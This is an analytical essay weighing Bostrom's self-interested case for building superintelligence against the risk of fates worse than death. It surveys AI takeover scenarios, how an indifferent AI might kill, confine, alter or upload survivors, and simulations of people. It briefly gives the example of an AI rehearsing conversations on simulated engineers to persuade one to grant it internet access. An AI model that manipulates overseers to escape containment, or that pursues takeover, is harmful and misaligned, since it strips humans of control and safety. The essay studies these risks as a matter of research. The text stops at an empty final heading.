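# Fates worse than death in AI catastrophes and the self-interested case for taking the risk

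## What is being compared

The self-interested case for taking the risk of advanced AI starts from the fact that people die. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human in nearly every field, might cure diseases and halt aging, but it might also kill everyone. Someone who expects to die within a few decades could accept a large risk, reasoning that they would lose only those decades in a catastrophe but gain many centuries if things go well. This reasoning assumes death is the worst possible outcome. If an AI might instead keep people alive in conditions worse than death, the person has more to lose than their remaining decades.

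A person with about 40 years left to live can ask whether they would be better off with the AI gamble or with ordinary mortality, even though nobody decides alone whether the world builds superintelligent AI. The AI gamble means building or accepting superintelligent AI for its possible benefits to oneself, at the risk of catastrophe. Ordinary mortality means living out a normal lifespan and dying of the usual causes. If the gamble succeeds, the person might live for about 1,400 years. If it fails, they may die in the catastrophe or survive it in a state worse than death. The figures of 40 and 1,400 years come from the philosopher Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

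| Outcome | Course | Probability | Value in good life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long good life | AI gamble | 1 − d − s | about 1,400 |
| Death in the catastrophe | AI gamble | d | 0 |
| Survival in a state worse than death | AI gamble | s | −D |
| Ordinary death after about 40 years | Ordinary mortality | 1 | 40 |

A good life-year is one year of life at today's ordinary quality, so ten years at half that quality count as five. The letter d stands for the probability of being killed in the catastrophe, s for the probability of a fate worse than death, and D for how bad that fate is, measured in good life-years. The last row is a simplification, because a person who turns the gamble down could still die early or live through a catastrophe that other people caused.

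Comparing the two courses means calculating the expected value of each, which is the sum of every outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom likens the gamble to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Suppose an operation offers a 90% chance of ten good years and a 10% chance of death during surgery. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or nine good life-years, so a patient who would otherwise have two should take it. A higher chance of death can lower that figure only as far as zero, but an outcome worse than death has a negative value and can take it below zero, even when most patients do well.

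### Misaligned, indifferent and hostile AI

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. For example, developers might train a system to make patients well but score it by what patients report, and end up with a system that aims at good reports and gets them by sedating people. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. For example, the systems that run factories, communications and weapons might stop obeying people, with nobody able to switch them off. What happens to people after that depends on the AIs' aims.

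An indifferent AI gives human welfare little or no weight but does not aim to harm people. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would demolish a city for its metal. A hostile AI harms people because harming them is one of its goals or serves as a threat, as when an AI holds captives and offers to spare them if a rival gives up resources. The forum post *Worse than an unaligned AGI* makes a similar contrast between an AI that intentionally torments people and the default case, an AI that treats them as atoms it could use for something else.

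These two kinds of AI, indifferent and hostile, match the table's rows for death and something worse only loosely. In a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the researcher Max Daniel pointed out that even a paperclip-making AI might cause suffering as a means to its ends. It might run conscious simulations to learn something useful, or create sentient "worker" programs that learn from suffering much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

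People who discuss these dangers often quote a single probability of "doom". The forum essay *Varieties of Doom* objects that the word covers a range of outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. Readers therefore can't determine d or s from such a figure unless they know which outcomes the speaker counted as doom.

An upload is a digital emulation of a particular person's brain. If an upload were conscious, it would widen the range of possible fates, because whoever ran the computer could speed it up, copy it, or keep it going far beyond a human lifespan. Daniel borrowed an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an upload named Greta refuses to run her owner's smart home. To make her obey, the operator speeds up her time, so that a few seconds for him are many months of solitary confinement for her. He has no interest in her suffering for its own sake.

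Whether Greta's fate would also be the fate of the person whose brain she emulates depends on what a person is. On one of the main views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out, we are human animals and persist only as long as the same animal does. People who hold this view need not fear for an upload as they fear for themselves, but they would have more reason to if they thought survival depended on psychological features, such as memory and character.

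### When continued life is worse than death

A fate worse than death is continued existence that is worse for the person, taken as a whole, than dying at its start would have been. If AIs took over and confined a survivor for 20 dull years at half the ordinary quality of life, those years would be worth ten good life-years. That is a bad outcome, since ordinary mortality would have brought the survivor 40 good life-years. But it is not a fate worse than death, because the survivor still does better than the people who died in the catastrophe.

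The definition borrows from a common way of judging whether a death harms the person who dies, which is to compare the welfare in their whole actual life with the welfare it would have contained had they not died then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five, her death was bad for her. If she would have had 25 bad years and then five good ones, her death was good for her overall.

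Hilda's missing years contain a bad stretch and a good stretch in both versions, so the presence of terrible years doesn't by itself settle whether living through them would be worse than death. A visit to the dentist is bad during the drilling but good for the patient overall. By the same reasoning, ten terrible years after a takeover, followed by rescue and a thousand good years, would leave the survivor better off than death would have, unless each terrible year was bad enough to cancel out a hundred good ones. A short recovery after a long ordeal would not be enough to make survival better than death.

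Duration therefore matters a great deal. Today even the worst illness ends when the patient dies. Medicine that could extend a good life to 1,400 years could presumably prolong a bad one for just as long, so the technology that makes the gamble attractive also removes the natural limit on how badly it can go.

Being able to die also limits how bad a fate can be. *Survey*, a forum thread about the bleakest plausible stories of cryonics (preserving the recently dead in the hope of reviving them later), includes a scenario in which a person is revived with massive brain damage and a nearly endless lifespan. Medicine eventually repairs the damage but cannot restore the memories. A reply judged this "not much worse than actual-death", because the person could still choose to die afterwards. Dying would not undo the years already suffered, but it would prevent more. A person might not have that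 choice if an AI controlled their body or the computer running their mind.

Placing death at zero is a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dead have no level of welfare at all, not even zero, just as a bag of concrete has none. The zero in the table means only that death adds nothing more, good or bad, to the total of the person's life, and that is enough to compare whole lives.

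Some views about death would cause more serious problems for the table. One is what McClure calls the "strong harm thesis", that dying is always bad for the one who dies. If it were true, no existence could be so bad that death would be better, and the third row would be empty. McClure argues against it from a principle about which futures are bad for a person, and Hilda's second case makes it hard to believe. Epicurus took nearly the opposite position, that being dead harms nobody, because everything good and bad lies in sensation and the dead have none. Anyone persuaded by this has less reason to gamble, because the death that the gamble is meant to avert would not harm them, while a fate worse than death, which they would feel, would be as bad as before.

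### One person's fate and s-risks

Most of the writing on AI and extreme suffering concerns s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, whoever or whatever suffers. Daniel explained them in terms of scope, which is how many individuals an outcome affects, and severity, which is how bad it is for each of them. The scheme goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which sorted risks into a grid with three scopes (personal, local and global) and two intensities (endurable and terminal). Among personal risks, for example, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal.

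Death is the most severe outcome in Bostrom's grid, as it is in the self-interested argument. Daniel extended the severity axis, observing that lifelong torture "with no chance of escape" is arguably worse than a fatal car crash, although each may affect only one person. An s-risk is at the far end of both axes because it would involve severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than all the suffering in Earth's history. A fate worse than death, considered for one person, is far along the severity axis but at the bottom of the scope axis.

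Either can therefore occur without the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists several possible causes of s-risks, including the exploitation of digital minds for large computations, detailed simulations of evolution, and the spread of wildlife through the universe by people who ignore the animals' suffering. Any of these could happen long after every human now alive had died, or while they were all living well. Greta's confinement is not an s-risk, as Daniel noted, and it would not become one if it lasted a million years. An estimate of the probability of s-risks is therefore not an estimate of s, the probability that this particular person ends up in a state worse than death.

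The term "personal disaster" is a closer fit. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, takes it from earlier work on bereavement, serious illness and famine, and understands it as a disaster for one individual. Most personal disasters leave a life that is still worth living, and a fate worse than death is the extreme case. Knutsson adds that many personal disasters together make a large-scale one. That is a reason for society to care about them, but it doesn't change the calculation for the person in the example, because D is the same for them whether they suffer alone or alongside billions.

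The comparison also covers only self-interest. A gamble could be good for a person who still has no right to take it. Knutsson imagines an old hermit, without family or other ties, who swims for pleasure despite some danger of drowning. Knutsson finds this much less troubling than imposing a risk on others. Superintelligent AI would expose everybody to risk, including people who never agreed to it.

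### Where the idea comes from

The best-known picture of an AI that denies people death is Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", published in a science fiction magazine in March 1967. In the story, a military supercomputer becomes conscious, kills nearly all of humanity out of hatred, and torments five survivors for more than a century, extending their lives indefinitely and preventing them from killing themselves. The story illustrates the concept but is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

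Researchers began to study large-scale future suffering systematically in the 2010s, often through the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel's group, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Their concern was moral. They asked how to prevent suffering among vast numbers of future beings and hardly considered what they themselves stood to lose.

People have debated the self-interested question mostly on internet forums, and often about cryonics, which involves a similar choice. Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, presents the basic argument for preservation as a wager: it might not work, but what do you have to lose? Story's essay is about the "trap objection" to that wager, and anyone who might wake up trapped does have something to lose. For AI, the forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish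 actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom has since modeled the individual's gamble in far more detail, assuming that failure means immediate death.

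## The calculation when death is the worst outcome

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once. If it succeeds, people live for about 1,400 more years instead of 40, so launching raises a person's life expectancy as long as x is below about 97%.

### How the 97% figure arises

Both lifespans come from population statistics. A newborn today can expect to live about 73 years, and the median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 remaining years. The figure of 1,400 comes from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, of whom about 0.07% die each year. If their risk of dying stayed at that level, they would live 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400, just as someone rolling a die needs six rolls on average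 to get a one. The medicine in the model therefore has to stop aging, but it doesn't have to prevent accidents.

Launching gives the person 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing with probability x, so it is better than ordinary mortality when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of success, 1 − x, must exceed 40/1,400, or about 2.9%, so the risk of death can be as high as 97.1%. A person who launches loses 40 years if they die and gains 1,360 if they survive. The gain is 34 times the loss, so a 1 in 35 chance of survival is enough to break even. In the earlier notation, x is d, and s is zero.

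Bostrom then lets the quality of life change as well as its length. The letter m stands for the chance of dying in a given year and q for the quality of life, with a subscript 0 for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. In the basic case m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400. Since a constant yearly risk of m gives an average of 1/m more years, life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ and life after a success is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

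(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

and rearranging this gives the general rule:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The fraction on the right is the value of ordinary mortality divided by the value of a success. If a success were worth twice as much as ordinary mortality, the fraction would be one half and the person should accept a risk of up to 50%. The table gives the highest tolerable risk of death for several cases that Bostrom works out.

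| Quality of life after a success | If success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

If success added only 20 years of life, with no change in quality, it would justify a one-in-three risk of death. The very high figures therefore depend on an enormous gain in the length or quality of life.

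The person must also be among those who benefit. A commenter on Bostrom's paper, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, suggested that only billionaires might get to live for 1,400 years. Suppose a success gave a person a 10% chance of receiving the treatment, and they otherwise lived their usual 40 years. A success would then give them 176 years on average, and the tolerable risk would fall to 77%.

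### Discounting, caution and waiting

Some people care less about distant years than about near ones. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, 3% a year in the middle case, which has the same effect on the calculation as an extra 3% yearly chance of dying. Life under ordinary mortality is then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and life after a success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The tolerable risk drops to 44%. Discounting has a far larger effect than any of the quality adjustments, because most of the 1,400 years are a long way off.

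People may also value each additional year less the more years they already have. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Economists represent this caution with a curve that flattens as the number of years grows. The tolerable risk in the basic case falls only from 97% to about 93% with the curvature that Bostrom takes from research in health economics and without discounting.

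The 97% figure also depends on the choice being now or never. If researchers are making AI safer year by year, a person might do better to wait. Waiting a year costs them about a 2.5% chance of dying of ordinary causes before the launch, and it gains them whatever reduction in risk a year of safety work brings. In Bostrom's timing model without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the cost and the gain are equal, which happens at a risk of

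(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives about 19%. One more year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, which is barely enough to make up for the chance of dying in the meantime. A person facing a 50% risk today should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, and a person facing an 80% risk should wait 13.8 years. Both should launch immediately if they had only one chance.

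Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, has the same structure, but the goal is humanity's survival. In Binder's main example, humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct from other causes, and the risk from launching superintelligence falls by 10% a year. Humanity should then wait until the launch risk is down to about 1%. In this example, an individual's chance of dying in a given year is about 25 times humanity's chance of extinction. Waiting is therefore more dangerous for the individual, who by the same reasoning should launch when the risk is down to about 19%.

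Binder concluded that better safety techniques could do harm because selfish actors launch sooner. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, a selfish actor who would have waited at 25% has reason to launch, although humanity would do better to wait for 1%. Binder also acknowledged leaving s-risks out of the model to keep it simple.

### Where worse outcomes drop out

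Bostrom defines failure as "immediate universal death". The value of launching is then (1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 0. The second term is always zero, so failure can't make the total negative.

The general rule allows for different qualities of life, but not for a bad existence. In the rule, q₁ describes life after a success, and Bostrom stipulates that both quality weights are positive. The rule fails without that condition. If life after the launch were as bad as today's life is good, q₁ would be −1 when q₀ is 1, and the right-hand side would come to about 103%. Anyone applying the rule mechanically would conclude that they should launch whatever the risk, when they should never launch. The error arises because dividing by a negative q₁ reverses the inequality.

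The more cautious versions of the model have the same limit. Their flattening curve raises the total number of good life-years to a fractional power, which is undefined in the real numbers when the total is negative. The curve can therefore represent a fear of dying early but not a fear of surviving in terrible conditions.

Bostrom limits the paper to "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish once they accepted its assumptions about technology. He leaves "arcane" ones for later, including theology, infinite ethics, simulation theory, trade between superintelligences, and digital minds with moral status. Fates worse than death are not on the list, but some of its items bear on them. Leaving out digital minds excludes most of the dangers an upload might face, as leaving out dealings between superintelligences does for cases in which one AI threatens captives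 to influence another.

### Survivors of a misaligned AI

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom notes that these calculations give the tolerable risk of extinction, and that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone. The tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%". On this view, a person might have reason to accept superintelligence even if they were certain it would be misaligned.

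This is correct only if the survivors do well. Suppose misalignment is certain and the person has a 50% chance of surviving it. (Estimates of how many people would survive vary.) Launching then beats the 40 good life-years of ordinary mortality only if survival is worth more than 80 on average. An AI that happened to leave people with excellent medicine might provide that much. If it left them alone to live out their 40 years, launching would be worth only 20 good life-years, and the person should decline.

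If survival were worse than death, a higher chance of surviving would make the gamble worse. If survivors lived for 1,400 years in a state slightly worse than nothing, with each year worth −0.05 good life-years, survival would be worth −70 good life-years. Launching would then be worth −35 at a 50% chance of survival and −63 at a 90% chance. Bostrom's note treats survival under a misaligned AI as a gain, which follows from the paper's assumptions but not from survival alone.

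### Objections to the list of outcomes

Several readers made this criticism when the paper appeared. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post pointed out that the argument compares ordinary life, longevity for everyone and death for everyone, but leaves out a fourth possibility, that AI makes things much worse than killing everyone would. The commenter's example was "inescapable servitude" for large numbers of people, which could happen if powerful people got AI to serve them and used it to dominate everyone else forever.

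In that example the AI does what its owners want, so it isn't misaligned, and nobody has to die. A person who estimated only the probability of extinction, or only the risk of misalignment, would therefore count it as a success and expect 1,400 good years.

Other readers doubted that servitude was likely. One replied that it would have no economic purpose once machines are better than humans at everything, though this wouldn't prevent cruelty for its own sake. The first commenter answered that the powerful want to feel socially dominant, which has little to do with economics. Another reader pictured a single ruler of a luxurious utopia whose inhabitants had been brainwashed enough to feel grateful, and thought this "not ideal" but arguably much better than a world with death and suffering. Neither side offered much evidence about what people with unlimited power would do. Still, servitude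 need not be a fate worse than death, since long and comfortable servitude might be worth more to a person than 40 free years.

Another commenter guessed that Bostrom had deliberately excluded risks of extreme suffering as arcane. Someone else objected that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane" because they happen every day, and that the medicine in the paper implies the power to inflict far worse ones. The objection is strong about what would be possible, because treatments that extend good lives could also extend miserable ones. But their existence doesn't show that anyone, human or AI, would use them that way. The objection is therefore a reason to think that D could be very large, but it is little help in estimating s.

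Bostrom replied to other commenters at some length but does not appear to have answered this objection in the comments or in a later version of the paper.

### Whether people would want the gamble

The mathematical statistician Haggstrom raises a different objection to the model in *Full speed ahead!*, arguing that most people's preferences are not narrowly about their own well-being. Asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, ordinary people would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would more likely doubt that the questioner was thinking clearly.

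Haggstrom is guessing at their answer, but suppose the guess is right. If someone with 40 years left cares only about their own years and refuses a 1% risk of death, they must value the longer life at less than 40/0.99 good life-years, which is about five months more than they already expect to have. Hardly anyone can value several extra centuries of good health so little. They more likely refuse because they don't believe the offer, dislike the kind of future it involves, or care about other people and humanity's survival.

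The model can accommodate disbelief through a lower probability of success, but concern for others is a reason to look beyond self-interest. Bostrom discusses people's care for their relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait longer for their grandchildren's sake while the young would hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people alive today and ignores those who care about future generations. He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that would apply even if the gamble were in everyone's interest.

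### What the model establishes

Turning down the gamble is not safe, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who puts down the revolver can expect to go on living as before. The choice is more like heart surgery, since a patient who refuses it still has heart disease. Anyone who objects to superintelligence only because it might kill them has to explain why that risk is worse than the near certainty of dying anyway.

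This part of the argument, which weighs one kind of death against another, is still in use. In late November 2026, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) opposed a pause in AI development, arguing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and called never developing superintelligence a fate worse than a moderate existential risk.

The point is weaker if people could live much longer without advanced AI. If ordinary medical research could give the person 200 years, the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 86%, and they would have more time to wait for safer AI. Some commenters complained that the paper gives such alternatives too little attention. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

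The calculation is valid for the outcomes it includes, and Bostrom claims little more for it. He told a critic that it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is "acceptable", because the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer opponents of AI who had claimed or implied that launching would shorten people's lives even at much lower risks. He also writes on his website that many of his papers there trace out what follows from particular assumptions, and that his overall views are more tentative. For a person worried about fates worse than death, the most important assumption is that the quality weights are positive, since a higher life expectancy benefits them only if the additional years are worth living.

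## Surviving under an indifferent AI

Bostrom's model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once. An indifferent AI might do that. But an AI that cared even slightly about people could spare them while giving up very little, and one that didn't care at all might still find some use for them. The quality of the survivors' lives would depend largely on why the AI kept them alive.

### Why an AI with no concern for people would kill them

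Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligence, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would have reasons to kill them. Plants and animals contain energy, which the AI could use to think faster or to send out spacecraft sooner. The sun contains far more, but the AI could take both, and capturing the sun's light would freeze the Earth. Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would probably be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it.

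People often argue that an indifferent AI might spare humans, since humans don't kill all the cows. Soares answers that humans can't yet turn a cow's ingredients into anything more useful to them. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and people keep the remaining horses because some enjoy having them around. An AI that could turn a person's atoms into a better worker would need a similar fondness for people to leave that person intact.

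Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend the same conclusion in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call survival a niche scenario and expect the AI to consume the Earth for its resources. They compare their title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralyzed, and they argue that this possibility is no reason to drink. But the difference between dying and surviving in a damaged state matters a great deal to someone comparing the AI gamble with ordinary mortality.

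### What sparing people would cost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Factories and power plants on a large enough scale could boil the oceans. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive through this would slow the expansion, but probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. These are self-described "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

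An AI that delays loses some resources because the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach. This takes billions of years, so a month's wait loses very little. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs would eventually have. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, gives a similar figure in a comment on Soares's post, where he says that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

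The resources an AI would need to keep humans alive depend on what it preserves. Protecting the Earth's environment would take the most, though Greenblatt thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to keep humans alive would therefore have some reason to choose an option that the survivors would not have chosen.

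The strategic reason Soares gives for an AI to kill people also looks weaker given these resource requirements. A commenter on the post pointed out that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the energy this would take is not large compared with the energy needed to keep the human alive.

An AI's slight concern for people would not always be enough to keep them alive. AIs racing one another to industrialize might be unable to risk any delay, since a lead of a few days could decide which of them got most of the resources. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An impatient AI might value the near future so highly that waiting a month would lose it more than a millionth of everything it wanted. Greenblatt also mentions an AI that slightly prefers human survival but never gets around to acting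 on that preference, just as human organizations rarely attend to very small priorities unrelated to their main work. If killing people helped an AI win power, a slight concern for them would probably not stop it.

### Whether an AI would care at all

An AI that places no value on human survival would not give up even a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive if it got nothing in return. Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt all accept this, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to care a little about human survival.

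Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about humans. Human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on goals such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Preferences seem to form messily, and an AI could easily pick up some small preference about the civilization that created it. In another exchange with Soares, Christiano added that humans are the only known highly intelligent minds, and that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind. Christiano therefore finds it odd to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans. He acknowledges that an AI's small preference could also be for people to die.

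*Niceness is unnatural* argues the opposite, that minds can get the benefits kindness gave human ancestors without being kind. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chess, where human players rely on dedication and the drive to win, but programs beat them without feeling either. An AI might likewise cooperate with people while it needed them and have no affection for them afterwards.

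A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that if developers knew how to make an AI care about people properly, it probably wouldn't take over. If an AI does take over, any concern it has for people is more likely to be distorted, for example into a wish to simulate crude humans who praise its work around the clock.

Christiano's position is easier to defend because a preference that accounts for only a trillionth of what an AI wants is hard to rule out, and nobody has observed an AI with the power to disregard people entirely. But the kindness of one species is weak evidence about minds that developers produce in a very different way. The reader's objection is more about what an AI would care about than how much it would care, so it bears on the survivors' conditions even if Christiano is right that there would be some.

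An AI that doesn't care about people might also keep them, or records of them, to sell to someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the most plausible story in which humans go on living. The AI scans everyone before they die, its probes eventually meet aliens with their own superintelligence, and the aliens buy a copy of the scans and run digital humans for their own purposes. They do not consider this a happy ending. Whether it would be good or bad for the digital humans depends on the buyer.

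### What survivors might face

The table arranges the main possibilities roughly from mild to severe.

| Condition | What the AI gains | How long it might last | Worse than death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent lives without power | Satisfies a slight concern for people's welfare | As long as the concern lasts | No |
| Shelters on a ruined Earth | Keeps people alive while industry expands | As long as the AI maintains them | Only if conditions are harsh |
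| Minds altered without consent | People more to its liking | Permanently | Unclear, perhaps equivalent to death |
| Unwanted uploading | Keeps people at the lowest cost | As long as the computers run | Possibly, and for a very long time |
| Experiments or simulations | Information | Until it has learned enough | Possibly, but perhaps briefly |

In the mildest case, people live comfortably but have no say over the future. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call this a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because humanity would be confined to a small habitat when it could have spread across the stars. A purely self-interested person would lose very little, and the AI's medicine could leave them far better off than they would be with a normal lifespan.

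Life in a shelter could be cramped and dull but still worth living. If it were worse than death, an AI that wanted people alive but did not care how they felt would add to the harm by extending their lives. It would also have a reason to prevent suicide.

An AI with preferences about people might also alter them to satisfy those preferences. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. If a person's survival depends on their memories and character, a drastic enough change would end that person and leave someone else in their body. The outcome would then be worth zero to the original person, whether the new one was happy or miserable. If people are human animals, the same person would survive the change, and any happiness or misery afterward would be their own.

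Greenblatt counts an alteration as a death if the person would consider it as bad as dying or worse, or if it would turn them into an extremely different person. Uploading also counts if the person would object to it on reflection, including over what happened to them afterwards. Taking d directly from Greenblatt's estimates would therefore include some outcomes that belong under s.

Uploading people against their will would let the AI keep them with very few resources and use the Earth for something else. It might store the scans without ever running them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves humanity as a historical record, in a file describing how people's atoms used to be arranged. A person stored this way would experience nothing, so for them it would be the same as death.

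Running the uploads would be riskier. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that puts everyone's digitized brain into a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people who learn to control the environment become dictators and rule until the stars die out. The AI does nothing cruel itself, but it lets some people take unlimited power over the others, who may have no way to leave or die. Their lives could be worse than death for longer than any human body could last.

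### Simulations and experiments

An AI might also use people, or copies of them, to learn something. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, and he calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". In Sotala and Gloor's summary of the idea (*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, 2017), the AI could put the simulated people in various situations to study human psychology and sociology, then destroy them. For example, an AI trying to persuade an engineer to give it internet access might test thousands of conversations on simulated engineers to find one that worked.

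The AI could create a conscious being without intending to. Yudkowsky points out that the best model for predicting a human might be detailed enough to be a person itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls s-risks "incidental" when they arise in this way, as unintended consequences of pursuing a large-scale goal.

An AI would have reason to run no more simulations than it needs, because they take computing power it could use for its main goals. It would also have no reason to cause more suffering than its research required. Bostrom expects an AI to discard simulations once it can learn nothing more from them. But *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor 2016) notes that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would have much more computing power left for other useful computations. Such an AI might also keep computing after it had met its goal. According to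 *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, an AI that wanted only ten paperclips could always become a little more certain that it had ten. It is less clear that studying people would make it more certain.

Most simulated people would also not be copies of anyone alive. A participant in the reading group said that mind crime "doesn't stop actual humans from doing their human things". An AI studying human psychology in general could invent its subjects, and there are so many possible human minds that it would be very unlikely to recreate a given person by chance. It would have to copy that person deliberately, from a brain scan or perhaps from detailed records. It would probably have the most incentive to do so before a takeover, when individual people could still switch it off.

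Even an exact copy of a person might not be that person, and if it isn't, its suffering gives them no self-interested reason to worry. The danger is clearer if the AI experiments on survivors' own bodies and brains. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would bother, since it could build minds far more interesting to study than human ones. This is a good reason to expect research on humans to end, though an AI might still want to know things about humans that it could learn only from them.

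The harm to a survivor is also limited if the AI's research eventually ends. Suppose an AI studied a survivor for two years and then killed them, and each of those years was bad enough to cancel out ten good ones. The survivor's fate would be worth −20 good life-years, which is worse than death, but the loss is small compared with the 1,400 years that success might bring. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, the same two years would feel like 2,000, and the loss would be 20,000 good life-years.

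### Whether slight concern would make survival tolerable

An AI that only needs information from people can stop keeping them once it has enough, but one that wants people to exist has a reason to keep them indefinitely. Their conditions then depend on what exactly it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only a narrow range of AI preferences would turn out well for humanity. They compare the AI to people who want to conserve nature but would, if they could, eliminate parasites that kill their hosts in agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change it. If the AI instead spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ended the first time someone wished for its destruction. It might separate people to stop them from killing each other, then let most of them ruin their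 lives with careless wishes. Or it might govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they expect the AI to kill everyone.

Most of these futures are bad without being clearly worse than death. A world governed forever by today's values might be no worse for the individual than today's world, and people who could wish for anything could presumably wish to die. In another of their examples, which is more worrying, the AI builds a small habitable world and satisfies people's desires for spite and vengeance as well as for love and joy. Anyone whom others hated could be in serious danger there, because the AI would not object to their being harmed.

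Soares made a similar argument, and Christiano replied that it misdescribes how helping works. Most people trying to help a weaker species would ask what it wanted, notice if it hated the proposal, and try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of its welfare to avoid doing something it considered as bad as murder. Soares answered that people might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This is a real danger, but it seems more likely to lead to strange lives than to unbearable ones, because people in great pain would object.

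Christiano's reply works only if the AI cares about what people want. If it does, a lack of resources is unlikely to be an obstacle, because an AI already keeping people in shelters would need very little more to give them good food, company and pain relief. An AI that cared only about the number of living humans would have no reason to provide these things or to withhold them.

Factory farms show how badly animals can fare when their keepers want something other than their welfare. Sotala and Gloor cite the argument that these farms exist because they are the most efficient way to produce meat, not because people wish to be cruel. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, the desire for efficiency could end the suffering. The comparison is partly reassuring for humans under an AI, which could probably get labor and materials more efficiently from machines than from captives, but it is less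 so if the AI wants humans themselves, because no machine could replace them.

More concern for people is therefore not always better for the person taking the gamble. An AI with no concern for people would most likely kill them, which is worth zero, while one that cared about them in the right way would give them a good life. Among indifferent AIs, those that value people's existence but not their welfare pose the greatest danger of a long fate worse than death. During the exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat toward the view that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and warp them to suit its preferences. If that is right, d is lower than Soares had thought, but some of the difference may have to be added to s.

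## AIs that would harm people on purpose

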